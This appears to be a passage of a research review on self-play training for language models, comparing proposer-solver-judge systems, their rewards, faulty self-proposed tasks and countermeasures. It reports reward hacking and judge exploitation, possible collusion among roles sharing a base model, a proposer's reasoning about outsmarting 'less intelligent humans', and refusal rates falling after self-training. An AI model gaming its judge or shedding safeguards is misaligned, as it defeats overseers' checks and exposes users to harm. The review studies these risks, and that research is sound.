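Verus can at least test a program against a weak specification, but no such tool exists for a resignation letter or career advice. Majority voting doesn't work either, because two good letters may not share a sentence, so R-Zero keeps to domains with checkable answers. A system that sets itself open-ended tasks still needs a way to tell whether a request was worth answering and whether the response was good. Usually a language model judges both, and the solver can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. Two systems from 2026 address this problem. G-Zero tries to work without a judge, and J-Zero trains its judge along with the proposer and solver.

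### G-Zero: a hint in place of an answer key

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) trains a proposer to write a request and a short hint about how to answer it. The prompt specifies challenging requests that a real user might make, mostly for tasks such as writing, advice and explanation, with no more than about one in six on mathematics or logic. The hint should guide the approach without giving the answer away. One published request was for a concise email persuading a non-profit to fund school art programmes. Its hint was to open with an anecdote or statistic, present the money as an investment and name measurable outcomes.

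The solver first answers without the hint. G-Zero then measures how much less probable that same answer becomes once the solver has the hint in its prompt. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words):

δ = (1/T) × sum over all tokens of [log P(token given the request) − log P(token given the request and the hint)]

The email example had a δ of 0.056, so the hint made each token about 5% less probable on average. Over 200 tokens, this makes the whole answer about 73,000 times less probable. An easy request gives a δ near zero because the solver would write much the same answer with or without the hint. A useless hint also gives a δ near zero, however hard the request.

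The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties, one for hints longer than 200 characters and one for requests that resemble others in the batch. The length penalty for a 400-character hint is 0.06, which is more than δ in the email example.

The weakness of δ is that it measures change rather than improvement. For example, a hint to answer in rhyming verse would also make an ordinary email improbable, even though verse would not improve the email.

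To train the solver, G-Zero samples one answer with the hint and one without, and treats the hinted answer as better. It applies Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one while keeping the model close to a frozen copy of itself. The training prompt omits the hint, so the solver learns to write as if it had received one.

The proposer learns to raise δ, but G-Zero trains the solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. Huang and colleagues argue that large shifts can destabilise training and that a high δ may mean the hint gave away the answer. The choice made little difference. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 33.95 before training, 34.96 after training on the lower half, 34.65 on all pairs and 34.04 on the upper half.

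The paper doesn't report how often the hinted answer was really better. It proves that the solver gets close to the best achievable policy under idealised conditions, but this guarantee weakens as wrong labels accumulate, so the proof doesn't establish that the labels are right. In the email example, the hinted answer has a livelier opening, but it is longer than the unhinted answer, although the request was for something concise. It also claims that arts students are four times more likely to gain academic recognition, and nothing in the system verifies this.

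### Two rounds of gains and a failed third

The researchers ran two rounds on a Qwen3 base model and on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. The average covers seven scores, of which only AlpacaEval measures open-ended quality. The AlpacaEval score is how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response over GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length.

| Model | Score | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero, round 1 | G-Zero, round 2 |
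|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | AlpacaEval | 8.94 | 8.04 | 9.07 | 8.47 |
| | Average of seven | 33.95 | 32.59 | 34.96 | 35.43 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | AlpacaEval | 24.12 | 21.74 | 23.88 | 27.86 |
| | Average of seven | 42.77 | 40.89 | 43.08 | 43.90 |

On Qwen3, the open-ended score fell slightly. The average rose because of two mathematics contests and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Huang and colleagues attribute the mathematics gain to skills learned from writing and advice, since mathematics and code made up less than 19% of the training pairs. They may be right, but each contest has only 30 problems and every score comes from a single run.

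A third round on Llama collapsed because the solver's answers had become so short that the filters rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. The researchers partly blame reward hacking, in which the proposer found odd hints that greatly changed the solver's probabilities without giving useful guidance. They also suspect that their length-corrected training objective made the answers shrink faster.

The typical δ rose in the second round on Qwen3, which the paper presents as a sign that the proposer was finding harder material for a stronger solver. Peculiar hints would also raise δ, so the increase could reflect either progress or the early stages of a collapse.

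### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models, a proposer, a solver and a judge. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge is an existing reward model that takes a request and a response and returns a number, which J-Zero converts to a score between 0 and 1. Each iteration trains the proposer for 5 steps, the solver for 15 and the judge for 8.

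The solver's reward is the judge's score. The proposer's reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − mean score of the solver's responses − repetition penalty)

Before training the solver, J-Zero samples a larger pool of requests and keeps those on which the judge's scores vary most. Here is how three requests might fare, with invented scores and no repetition penalty:

| Request | Judge's scores for five responses | Proposer's reward | Standard deviation of scores |
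|---|---|---|---|
| Say hello | 0.95 each time | 0.05 | 0 |
| Write a tactful resignation email | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Write a 500-word speech in under 100 words | 0.1 each time | 0.90 | 0 |

The filter would keep the contradictory request out of the solver's training, but the proposer would still earn the highest reward for writing it.

### Preference pairs with the winner fixed in advance

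J-Zero trains its judge on pairs of responses in which one is labeled as better. It labels them by how the models produced each response, because training would reinforce the judge's biases if the judge picked the winners itself. J-Zero builds new pairs in every iteration.

In a role-asymmetry pair, the solver and the proposer answer the same request. The solver's answer is treated as the better one because the solver has trained to answer well, while the proposer has trained only to write difficult requests.

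In a subtask-amplification pair, the proposer splits the request into three to five smaller tasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. For a request to plan a week in Paris with two children, the subtasks might cover transport, hotels, activities and restaurants. The combined answer counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. These pairs are meant to expose the judge to better responses than the solver can yet write directly.

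The judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds, with the loss

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−d)))

where d is the judge's raw score for the winner minus its raw score for the loser. If the winner scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

The fixed winners aren't always the better responses. Chu and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in every pair, in both orders. In the first iteration, its choices matched 87.9% of the role-asymmetry labels but only 21.1% of the subtask-amplification labels, presumably because a weak solver gets the subtasks wrong too. With equal numbers of each, about 54.5% of all labels matched Claude's choices, which is close to chance. Agreement on amplification pairs passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%, while agreement on role-asymmetry pairs fell to about 66%.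 Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always has a usable signal. That seems fair for the later iterations, but J-Zero might do better without the amplification pairs in the first three, which the paper doesn't test.

### How much the trained judge adds

The tests cover eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and three for open-ended responses. The frozen-judge column is J-Zero without judge training.

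| Model | Tests | Before training | R-Zero | G-Zero | Frozen judge | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | Checkable | 44.91 | 49.64 | 47.41 | 52.72 | 54.38 |
| | Open-ended | 9.58 | 12.66 | 10.89 | 16.37 | 20.81 |
| Qwen3, 8B | Checkable | 50.67 | 54.99 | 53.07 | – | 58.55 |
| | Open-ended | 13.23 | 15.54 | 15.31 | – | 23.41 |

J-Zero was still improving after ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. With a frozen judge, the 4B model kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off. Its open-ended score fell to 18.71 without the amplification pairs and to 19.55 without the role-asymmetry pairs. Chu and colleagues chose each method's stopping point by its scores on these same benchmarks, which inflates every method's results.

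The paper describes judge training as the key driver of sustained improvement. Judge training does explain why the gains continued, but the frozen judge alone produced 60% of the open-ended gain and 82% of the gain on checkable tests.

The paper attributes the plateau to the solver reaching the limit of what a fixed judge can distinguish. If so, a smaller judge should do worse, but the 4B model scored 19.58 on the open-ended tests with a frozen 3B judge, three points higher than with the frozen 8B judge. Training the 3B judge raised the score to 22.33, so the choice of starting judge mattered about as much as training it.

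That starting judge also makes J-Zero's "zero data" label misleading. J-Zero meets the usual definition, since its preference pairs contain no human labels and the loop uses no human-made problem set. But its judge comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of reward models built with 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, using both human supervision and language-model judges working under human guidance. The loop therefore depends on a great deal of human preference data through the solver's reward.

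Much of what the Qwen3 base models gained from J-Zero may be the ordinary benefit of learning what people like in a response. In a further experiment consistent with this, J-Zero raised the open-ended score of Llama 3.2 Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, only from 16.97 to 17.32.

### When all three roles share a base model

A proposer, solver and judge that start from the same model are likely to share its blind spots. Suppose the model favours long answers with many headings. The proposer can write vague requests that suit such answers, the solver can write the answers, and the judge can score them highly. Researchers call this collusion, though it can happen without communication or planning if the rewards all favour the same behaviour.

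J-Zero tests this risk only partly, because its main judge derives from Llama and its main solvers from Qwen. Its proposer also gets a higher reward when the judge's scores are low, so it has no incentive to help the solver score well. The role-asymmetry pairs are the weak point. If the solver starts adding headings and the proposer doesn't, the judge can learn to prefer headings and then reward the solver for adding more.

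The best evidence against such a drift is that the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over the ten iterations. On the hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style, it rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, which suggests that the judge did not become more easily swayed by style in general. But RM-Bench is a fixed set, so it can't show whether the judge overrates the particular responses this solver has learned to write.

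*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real test. Its proposer, solver and judge all start from the same model, and the judge stays frozen. The proposer reads a Wikipedia page and writes a task, such as a summary or a plan. The solver has to search for the information. The judge, which also has the page, writes criteria and marks the solver's response against them. The proposer's reward peaks when the responses meet half of the criteria on average.

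Two safeguards limit exploitation. The judge rejects tasks that are unrelated to the page or don't clearly identify their subject, and a penalty reduces the reward for long answers. Kwan and colleagues removed each safeguard in turn on an 8B Qwen3 model and had GPT-5.4-mini score the results:

| Version | Average on eight open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Both safeguards, three iterations | 43.1 |
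| No check on tasks | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

Without the task check, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that did not draw on the page. Responses to these still got middling scores, so the proposer continued to be rewarded while the solver learned less and less. Without the length penalty, the solver gained reward by writing longer answers, which the judge scored higher, and even shortened its reasoning to make room for them.

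Both versions performed close to the full method for two iterations and failed in the third. An experiment that stopped after two iterations would have missed both failures, which is a reason for caution about G-Zero's two successful rounds.

With the safeguards, three roles from one model improved for all three iterations on each of three base models. The 8B Qwen3 model beat a version trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, which scored 41.5. The source page seems to matter more than the judge's skill at marking. Changing the size of the marking model moved the average by only 0.7 points, but using a 4B model to write the criteria lowered it by 2.8. The smaller model often left out facts from the page, so any response on the right topic could pass.

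*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one 3B Qwen2.5 model as proposer, solver and judge, and rewards the judge only for giving its score in the right format. Training in the other roles can change the judge's standards, and nothing in the method corrects them. The model's average benchmark score still rose from 55.33 to 59.87 in the best setting, which also used 967 human-written questions without their answers. But all the benchmarks have reference answers or tests, so they don't measure the quality of open-ended answers, which a change in the judge's standards would damage. More than half of the gain remained when the solver role received no training, so most of it may have little to do with the judge's verdicts on answers.

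Another option is to keep some real tasks in the training data. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws half of each batch from an existing training set. Its judge model is fixed but keeps adding criteria, including negative ones for responses that game the existing list.

### Outside judges that disagree

Neither G-Zero nor J-Zero reports human ratings. Both use outside language models to score open-ended responses, and their results conflict. Before any training, the same 8B Qwen3 model scored 8.94 on AlpacaEval in the G-Zero experiments, where a large Qwen3 model was the judge, and 12.93 in the J-Zero experiments, where the judge was the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Training with either R-Zero or G-Zero lowered the score slightly in the G-Zero experiments but raised it to about 18.4 in the J-Zero experiments.

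The training runs also differed, so the judges may not fully explain the conflicting results. But if two groups can't agree on whether a method helped or hurt, a gain of a few points on this benchmark is weak evidence of improvement. Both judges also come from the same family as the model they scored, so they may share its preferences, a bias that an outside check should exclude.

Researchers could also have people compare responses from early and late iterations without knowing which was which. An outside judge could score the solver's own responses in every iteration, and researchers could plot those scores against the internal judge's. If the internal scores kept rising while the outside ones stalled, the solver would be learning to raise its judge's scores without giving better responses.

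## Trivial, degenerate and unsolvable tasks compared across the cases

An outside judge that scores a solver's answers can still miss faults in the questions. These faults are easier to identify when answers are either right or wrong, and similar ones occur in mazes, programs, theorems and word problems.

### Seven kinds of bad task

| What the solver faces | How often it succeeds | Recorded instance |
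|---|---|---|
| A task it has already mastered | Always, or nearly | Levels that regret-based methods stored for practice although agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts |
| A padded copy | As often as on the original | Programs in Absolute Zero that only return the result of an older program |
| A task it can guess but not learn | At the rate of chance | Probably some of SPICE's medical multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options were often implausible |
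| An ambiguous task | As often as it picks the answer in the key | Python programs whose output depends on the ordering of a set, in the experiments of Pu and colleagues |
| A wrongly labelled task | As often as it makes the key's mistake | R-Zero's third-round questions, of which 37% had a wrong pseudo-label |
| An impossible task | Never | Forces that kept a simulated hopping robot's reward at zero |
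| A repeat of earlier tasks | More often with each repetition | R-Zero's later questions, of which 84% matched one from an earlier round |

Difficulty rewards mostly give the proposer little or nothing for tasks that the solver always or never gets right, so they handle mastered and impossible tasks reasonably well. The other five kinds of task can have any solve rate, including the rates that give the proposer the highest reward.

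### Two invented tasks under six rewards

Nobody can work out the answer to "Is the number Anna is thinking of even?", so suppose a solver says yes or no at random. Ten answers split 5–5 about 25% of the time, 6–4 about 41% and 7–3 about 23%. The larger side averages 62% of the answers, which earns R-Zero's proposer a reward of about 0.75 before the repetition penalty. The question also passes R-Zero's filter in each of those three splits, so it has an 89% chance of reaching the solver's training set.

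The other task is a program. Absolute Zero bans Python's hashing modules, but a proposer can scramble a number with ordinary arithmetic:

```python
def f(x):
    for _ in range(500):
        x = (x * x + 7) % 1000003
    return x % 4
```

This program imports nothing, finishes almost instantly and always gives the same output, so it passes every check. To work out the output, the solver would have to square numbers of up to six digits 500 times in its reasoning. If it guesses 0, 1, 2 or 3 at random instead, it is right 25% of the time. The proposer's expected reward is then 0.75 − 0.75⁸, or 0.65, the highest Absolute Zero's formula allows.

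The table gives the expected reward for both tasks. All the rewards except R-Zero's need an answer key, so suppose the key's answer to the question about Anna is "yes".

| Reward | Anna's number | Scrambling program |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, ten answers | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Absolute Zero, eight attempts | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Dr. Zero, five attempts | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Search Self-play | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
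| Regret, comparing averages | 0 | 0 |

Regret is zero because a reference agent that also has to guess does no better than the solver. This holds only if the method compares the two agents' averages. PAIRED subtracts the solver's average from the reference agent's best attempt, and with four attempts each, luck alone would give both tasks a regret of about 0.43. Private information, as in Search Self-play, would also distort regret. If the reference agent had read Anna's number in a document, the regret would stay at 0.5.

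### Difficulty is not the same as room to learn

As with the hidden coin toss, a single measurement of the current solver's solve rate doesn't show whether practice will help. Suppose a solver gets a long addition right 25% of the time because it tends to forget a carry. The addition and the scrambling program earn the same reward, but practice might raise the solve rate on the addition to 80%, while the rate on the scrambling program would stay at 25%.

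Training on the scrambling program wastes time and also adds noise to the model's updates. If two of eight guesses happen to match, GRPO gives each lucky attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each unlucky one −0.58. The update then makes whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses more probable, with the same weight as if that reasoning had produced the correct answers.

Even a reward for improvement could fail with pseudo-labels, because it helps only if the answer key comes from outside the solver. If six of ten answers to the question about Anna are "yes", R-Zero trains the solver to say "yes", and next time eight might agree. The measured solve rate would then rise from 60% to 80%, although the solver would know nothing more about Anna's number.

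How much guessing matters depends on the number of possible answers. A solver has practically no chance of guessing a formal proof, or a program that must match ten input-output pairs. A partial defence for code would be to run each proposed program on many inputs and reject it if it produces only a few different outputs, though this would also remove sound puzzles with yes-or-no answers.

### How many proposed tasks are bad

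Models write many unsuitable tasks even when no reward encourages it. In *The Token Games* (2026), language models take turns writing a puzzle and a sample solution, and an opponent then tries to solve the puzzle. Opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles, and in another 28.2% the proposer's solution was wrong. The remaining 16% or so were sound and hard enough to beat the opponent.

The balance between these faults varied by model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a wrong solution to 51.2% of its own puzzles, while opponents solved 82.0% of the puzzles written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wrong solutions often came from arithmetic errors or misunderstandings of how Python behaves. These duels involve no training, so the figures may show how a proposer starts out, but not how a difficulty reward changes it.

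In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sampled 200 questions from each training round, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each was valid. Invalid questions had missing conditions, unclear definitions or contradictory assumptions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter is supposed to remove badly posed questions, but it lowered the proportion of valid ones. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. Compared with the proportion before filtering, this implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The question about Anna suggests why. A solver often gives the same answer repeatedly to a valid question, so the filter discards it as too easy. Its guesses at an unanswerable question vary by about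 as much as the filter requires, so that question passes.

Removing the filter lowered R-Zero's scores in the ablation by Huang and colleagues, but that test ran for only three rounds and ended before the share of invalid questions reached its highest level.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, and in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them while trying to keep their subject and difficulty. Scores were similar early in training but ended at 49.9 with the repaired questions and 46.5 with the originals. The untrained model scored 46.2, so training on the set that was 40% invalid produced almost no net gain. The repaired questions also benefit from a much stronger model's skill at writing problems, which may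 explain part of the gap.

Repetition also grew. When GPT-5.6 Sol grouped samples of the solver's training questions by underlying mathematical task, the five largest groups held 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because its word-based clustering split the largest group into 22 clusters. If half the questions in a batch of 128 were of one type, each would lose 0.5 if they formed a single cluster, but only about 0.02 if they were split evenly into 22.

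Benchmark averages can hide the damage that faulty tasks do. When Pu and colleagues admitted 40% of the programs that failed their execution check, the solver's accuracy on the kind of task it was practising fell to 0.4%, but its average across a broader set of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%.

### PasoDoble: a floor under the solve rate

PasoDoble, the system in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, guards against wrong answer keys by refusing to pay for questions that the solver almost never gets right. Its proposer reads a passage from a collection of mathematical texts and writes a question with an answer. The solver, a separate model, makes six attempts without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is

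reward = 1.1 − p-hat + 0.2 × novelty if p-hat is above 0.2, and 0 otherwise

Novelty is the share of the last 100 questions that have little wording in common with the new one. The reward is also 0 if novelty is below 0.3. With six attempts, the floor of 0.2 requires at least two successes. By the same arithmetic as for Absolute Zero, this requirement moves the best true solve rate to about one half. Ignoring novelty, the scrambling program would earn 0.32 on average, well below the maximum of 0.50. The question about Anna would still earn 0.50, so the floor deters questions with a low chance of a correct guess but not those with an even chance.

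The researchers used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sampled 100 question-answer pairs at each of several points in the first 200 training steps, and compared the answers with GPT-5 mini's.

| Solver's success on the question | Proposer's answer correct |
|---|---|
| All six attempts | 90% |
| Two to five attempts | 73% |
| One attempt or none | 31% |

The solver trains only on the middle group, so about a quarter of its reference answers are wrong. Nearly a third of the questions discarded for falling below the floor had correct answers, and these are presumably the hard, valid questions that a solver most needs. A floor of three successes in six would keep only about 80% as many pairs as a floor of two.

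Over those 200 steps, the share of all the proposer's answers that were correct rose from 50% to 59%, so the proposer didn't learn to write faulty questions. GPT-5 mini rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. The average stayed between about 1.8 and 2.2 with texts, and fell from about 2.9 to 2.7 without them.

The researchers attribute this decline to the zero reward for questions that are too hard. The rest of the formula also makes easy questions a safe choice, because a novel question that the solver always gets right still earns about 0.3. The decline is small, and each point is based on 100 questions.

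The texts had a clearer effect on variety. Questions written from texts covered a broad range of mathematical subjects throughout training, while those written without texts were mostly algebra, geometry and calculus, with algebra's share growing. Without texts, the proposer also seems to have relied more on memory. Given the first 80% of a question written without texts, the untrained model completed it word for word in 22% of cases for questions from the start of training and 31% for questions written after 200 steps. For questions written from texts, the rate stayed between 7% and 15%.

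Some of that variety comes from the passages themselves, because the proposer copied 40% to 49% of its questions straight from them. The 4B model scored 51.2 on average with the passages and 46.2 without them. For the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, removing the passages raised scores by about a point. The researchers suggest that these models couldn't understand the passages well enough to write correct answers. They tested removing the novelty reward only on the 1.7B model, and its average fell from 38.3 to 34.7.

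### Proposers that did not drift

Li and colleagues also offer the strongest evidence that decline isn't inevitable. Their method, R-Quest, keeps R-Zero's voting but first trains the solver to reply INVALID to badly posed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the training examples, which came from five rounds of R-Zero. During self-play, the solver attempts each new question nine times, and the proposer loses reward if more than half of the replies are INVALID.

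The valid share of R-Quest's questions rose from 88.0% in the first round to between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten. Over ten rounds, R-Quest's mathematics average reached 51.9, while R-Zero's fell to 34.6, far below the untrained model's. By the tenth round, the majority answer was correct for 54.7% of R-Quest's valid questions and 2.1% of R-Zero's. R-Zero's valid share didn't fall steadily, and rose from 39.5% in the fifth round to 49.0% in the tenth.

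GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training examples and judged the results, so some of the high valid share could reflect the proposer adapting to what that model labels valid. The benchmark scores don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Drift can also depend on the proposer's input. In a Lean theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay*, the proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. With a plain difficulty reward, fewer than 1% of the conjectures were near-copies of the original theorem by iteration 40, probably because the solver can easily prove a copy of a theorem it has already proved, so the copy receives little reward.

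The method's own reward did much worse. It favours tasks whose effect on the solver's weights is similar to that of a reference, which here was the original theorem's proof. A copy of the theorem has almost the same effect, and by iteration 75 near-copies made up 96% of the conjectures. Many were the same theorem with the names changed.

### What the countermeasures gained and cost

The scores below come from different models and tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

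| Countermeasure | Score with it | Score without it | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution check on programs (Pu and colleagues) | 71 | 0.2 | Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals enter the pool |
| Solve-rate filter (R-Zero) | 49.1 | 47.4 | Raises the share of invalid questions |
| Penalty on similar wording (R-Zero) | 49.1 | 45.8 | Misses reworded repeats |
| Vote on validity (R-Quest) | 51.6 | 50.3 | Needs labels from a stronger model |
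| Comparison of question types (R-Quest) | 51.6 | 51.0 | Eight extra model judgements per question |
| Stronger reference solver (SWE-growth) | 31.7 | 29.1 | Needs a stronger model, and the two versions differ in other ways |
| Reference bugs (Choi and colleagues) | 36.1 | 29.1 | Needs 900 collected bugs |
| 32 human problems as a guide (*CompassPlay*, coding) | 58.4 | 56.9 | 95 GPU-hours instead of 71 |

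The execution check has by far the largest effect, but it doesn't sustain the supply of tasks. In one set of runs, the proposer contributed new problems for about 160 steps. The solver then improved more slowly by practising stored problems, and stopped improving after about step 440. Relaxing the check did not produce more usable tasks. Pu and colleagues, who ran these experiments, attribute the shortage to the narrow range of difficulty that suits the solver, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

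In one run, the check was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failures. Accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% when the check was strict throughout. Letting through 5% of failures from the start had lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so part of the later difference may be due to chance.

Without the check, accurate rewards for the proposer did not prevent collapse. A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's answers than when it used the proposer's own claimed answers. Pu and colleagues suggest that the more accurate rewards led the proposer to write cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers could agree sooner, whether or not they were correct.

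A validity check can also be too strict. In the tenth round, R-Quest's solver rejected 86.4% of invalid questions in a separate test set. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%, so it accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. The vote of nine may be more accurate than the single replies in this test, but the method probably still discards many sound questions. The check also had to keep learning, because with a frozen judge of validity the mathematics average was 49.9, no better than the 50.3 without any validity feedback.

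Filters on the solve rate take little extra computation because the proposer's reward requires the same attempts anyway. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* removes problems that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts, to ensure that a correct solution exists and that there is still something to learn. This would remove few guessable tasks. The question about Anna would pass such a filter 99% of the time and the scrambling program 90%.

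Novelty checks can also be more or less strict. R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare each new question with eight others from its batch, and one match cancels the reward. If 10% of the batch is of the same type as a question, that question passes 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and if 30% is, it passes 6% of the time. With 16 comparisons instead of eight, the five largest groups of questions shrank from 30.0% to 16.8% of the fourth round's questions, but mathematics scores were lower in every round. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule also blocked harder versions of familiar problems, which a solver needs to progress.

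Without a novelty judgement, R-Quest's performance declined late in the ten rounds but stayed above that of the untrained model. It collapsed without validity feedback, which suggests that invalid questions do more lasting damage than repeated ones.

A reference solver is the only countermeasure in the table that distinguishes hard tasks from impossible ones. A filter on the solve rate would have discarded the bugs in SWE-growth that only the stronger model could repair. But a reference solver doesn't help with a badly labelled task if both models make the same mistake.

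Human examples can keep a proposer's tasks close to the ones people care about, but the proposer may copy any examples it can see. In the Lean experiment, *CompassPlay* had to multiply the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original. With this change, the method proved as many of the target theorems as the difficulty reward had in 150 iterations and used 40% fewer GPU-hours, though each was run only once. The coding version didn't need this correction because the 32 human problems never appeared in the proposer's prompt.

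## Safety and oversight when a model sets its own tasks

The countermeasures in these systems are mostly meant to keep the solver learning. They don't test for other effects of the training, such as the model no longer refusing to help with a crime. Such effects are harder to oversee when a model writes the tasks, because no person chose the individual problems and there may be too many to read.

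Absolute Zero can propose up to 96,000 tasks in a run of 500 steps. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 200 working days to read them all, and 7,500 to read STP's 3.6 million conjectures. Human-written sets can also be too large to read (one of the models compared with Absolute Zero trained on 484,000 problems), but researchers can sample a fixed set before training starts, and the sample stays representative. Self-proposed tasks don't exist until training is under way, and they change with the model. R-Zero's questions became much less likely to be valid over five rounds, so a check of the first round would have been a poor guide to the rest.

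*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can add safety examples to a curated training set, but that this is harder when the model generates the data. The paper calls self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution".

### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages in the reasoning of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and printed one from step 132 of its training. The model, apparently while proposing a task, wrote that it should design a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be hard to deduce, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They conclude that their method still needs oversight, and list the safe management of such systems as a problem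 they didn't address.

Much of the wording has an innocent explanation. The proposer's prompt describes the puzzle as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject" and instructs the model to write a program whose result is hard to predict. The proposer also gets a higher reward when the solver usually fails. A model with this prompt and reward could easily produce a line about outsmarting people, especially a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to behave as an assistant.

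By step 132 the model had written about 50,000 training responses, so one passage shows almost nothing about how often such text appears. It also doesn't show that training caused the text, because the untrained model might write the same thing given the same prompt. Researchers could test this by giving the untrained model and several later versions the same few thousand prompts and counting similar passages. A rising count would be evidence about what the model writes while setting puzzles, but only weak evidence about what it would do elsewhere.

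The passage does expose a gap in the checks, because the reasoning before the program doesn't affect the proposer's reward. If the program that followed was valid and suitably hard, the update would have made the whole response more probable, including the remark about less intelligent humans.

### Refusals before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues tested the safety of the released Absolute Zero models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, before and after self-training. The safe rate, the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rates as safe, fell for every model. In a separate run of 200 steps, they tested two 7B models every ten steps and found that the rate declined gradually.

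Researchers found similar declines in two other systems. AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks, had trained an already instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model. SEAgent, which operates a computer, builds its curriculum from its own recent failures. After self-training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

The Absolute Zero results are hard to interpret because those models started as base models, which have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests. A base model may respond to such a request with rambling text that a judge rates as safe. If training teaches it to answer whatever it is asked, its safe rate will fall even though it had little safeguard to begin with.

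Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, avoid this problem by starting from three small instruction-tuned models. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, a method that treats the majority answer as correct and that they describe as training on self-generated mathematics problems. They then measured how many of 520 harmful requests each model refused. With both methods, refusal rates fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The exact figures are for EVOL-RL:

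| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

This is the clearest evidence that such training can weaken a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show that self-proposed tasks are the cause. Liu and colleagues cite findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. Their main comparison lacks a model trained for the same number of steps on human-written problems, so it can't separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of further training.

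Refusals might fade partly because of how the model is rewarded. In Absolute Zero, a solver that declined to answer a puzzle would lose points, and no puzzle gives it a reason to refuse. Shao and colleagues add that safety training may be shallow because developers usually apply it late, which may make it easy to undo. They also report that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

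### Is the decline inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group of models can't keep improving itself, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at once.

Their argument treats human safety standards as a probability distribution over texts. In an isolated system, the next version of the model depends on those standards only through the current version. A basic result in information theory then gives

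information about the standards in round t + 1 ≤ information about the standards in round t

The inequality shows that the information can't increase, but not that it must decline. Wang and colleagues add that each round trains on a limited sample, and that nothing maintains behaviour missing from that sample. Code puzzles never call for refusals, so the erosion of refusals is likely but not inevitable. Developers could also keep a copy of the original model, which would preserve the information, and compare later versions with it.

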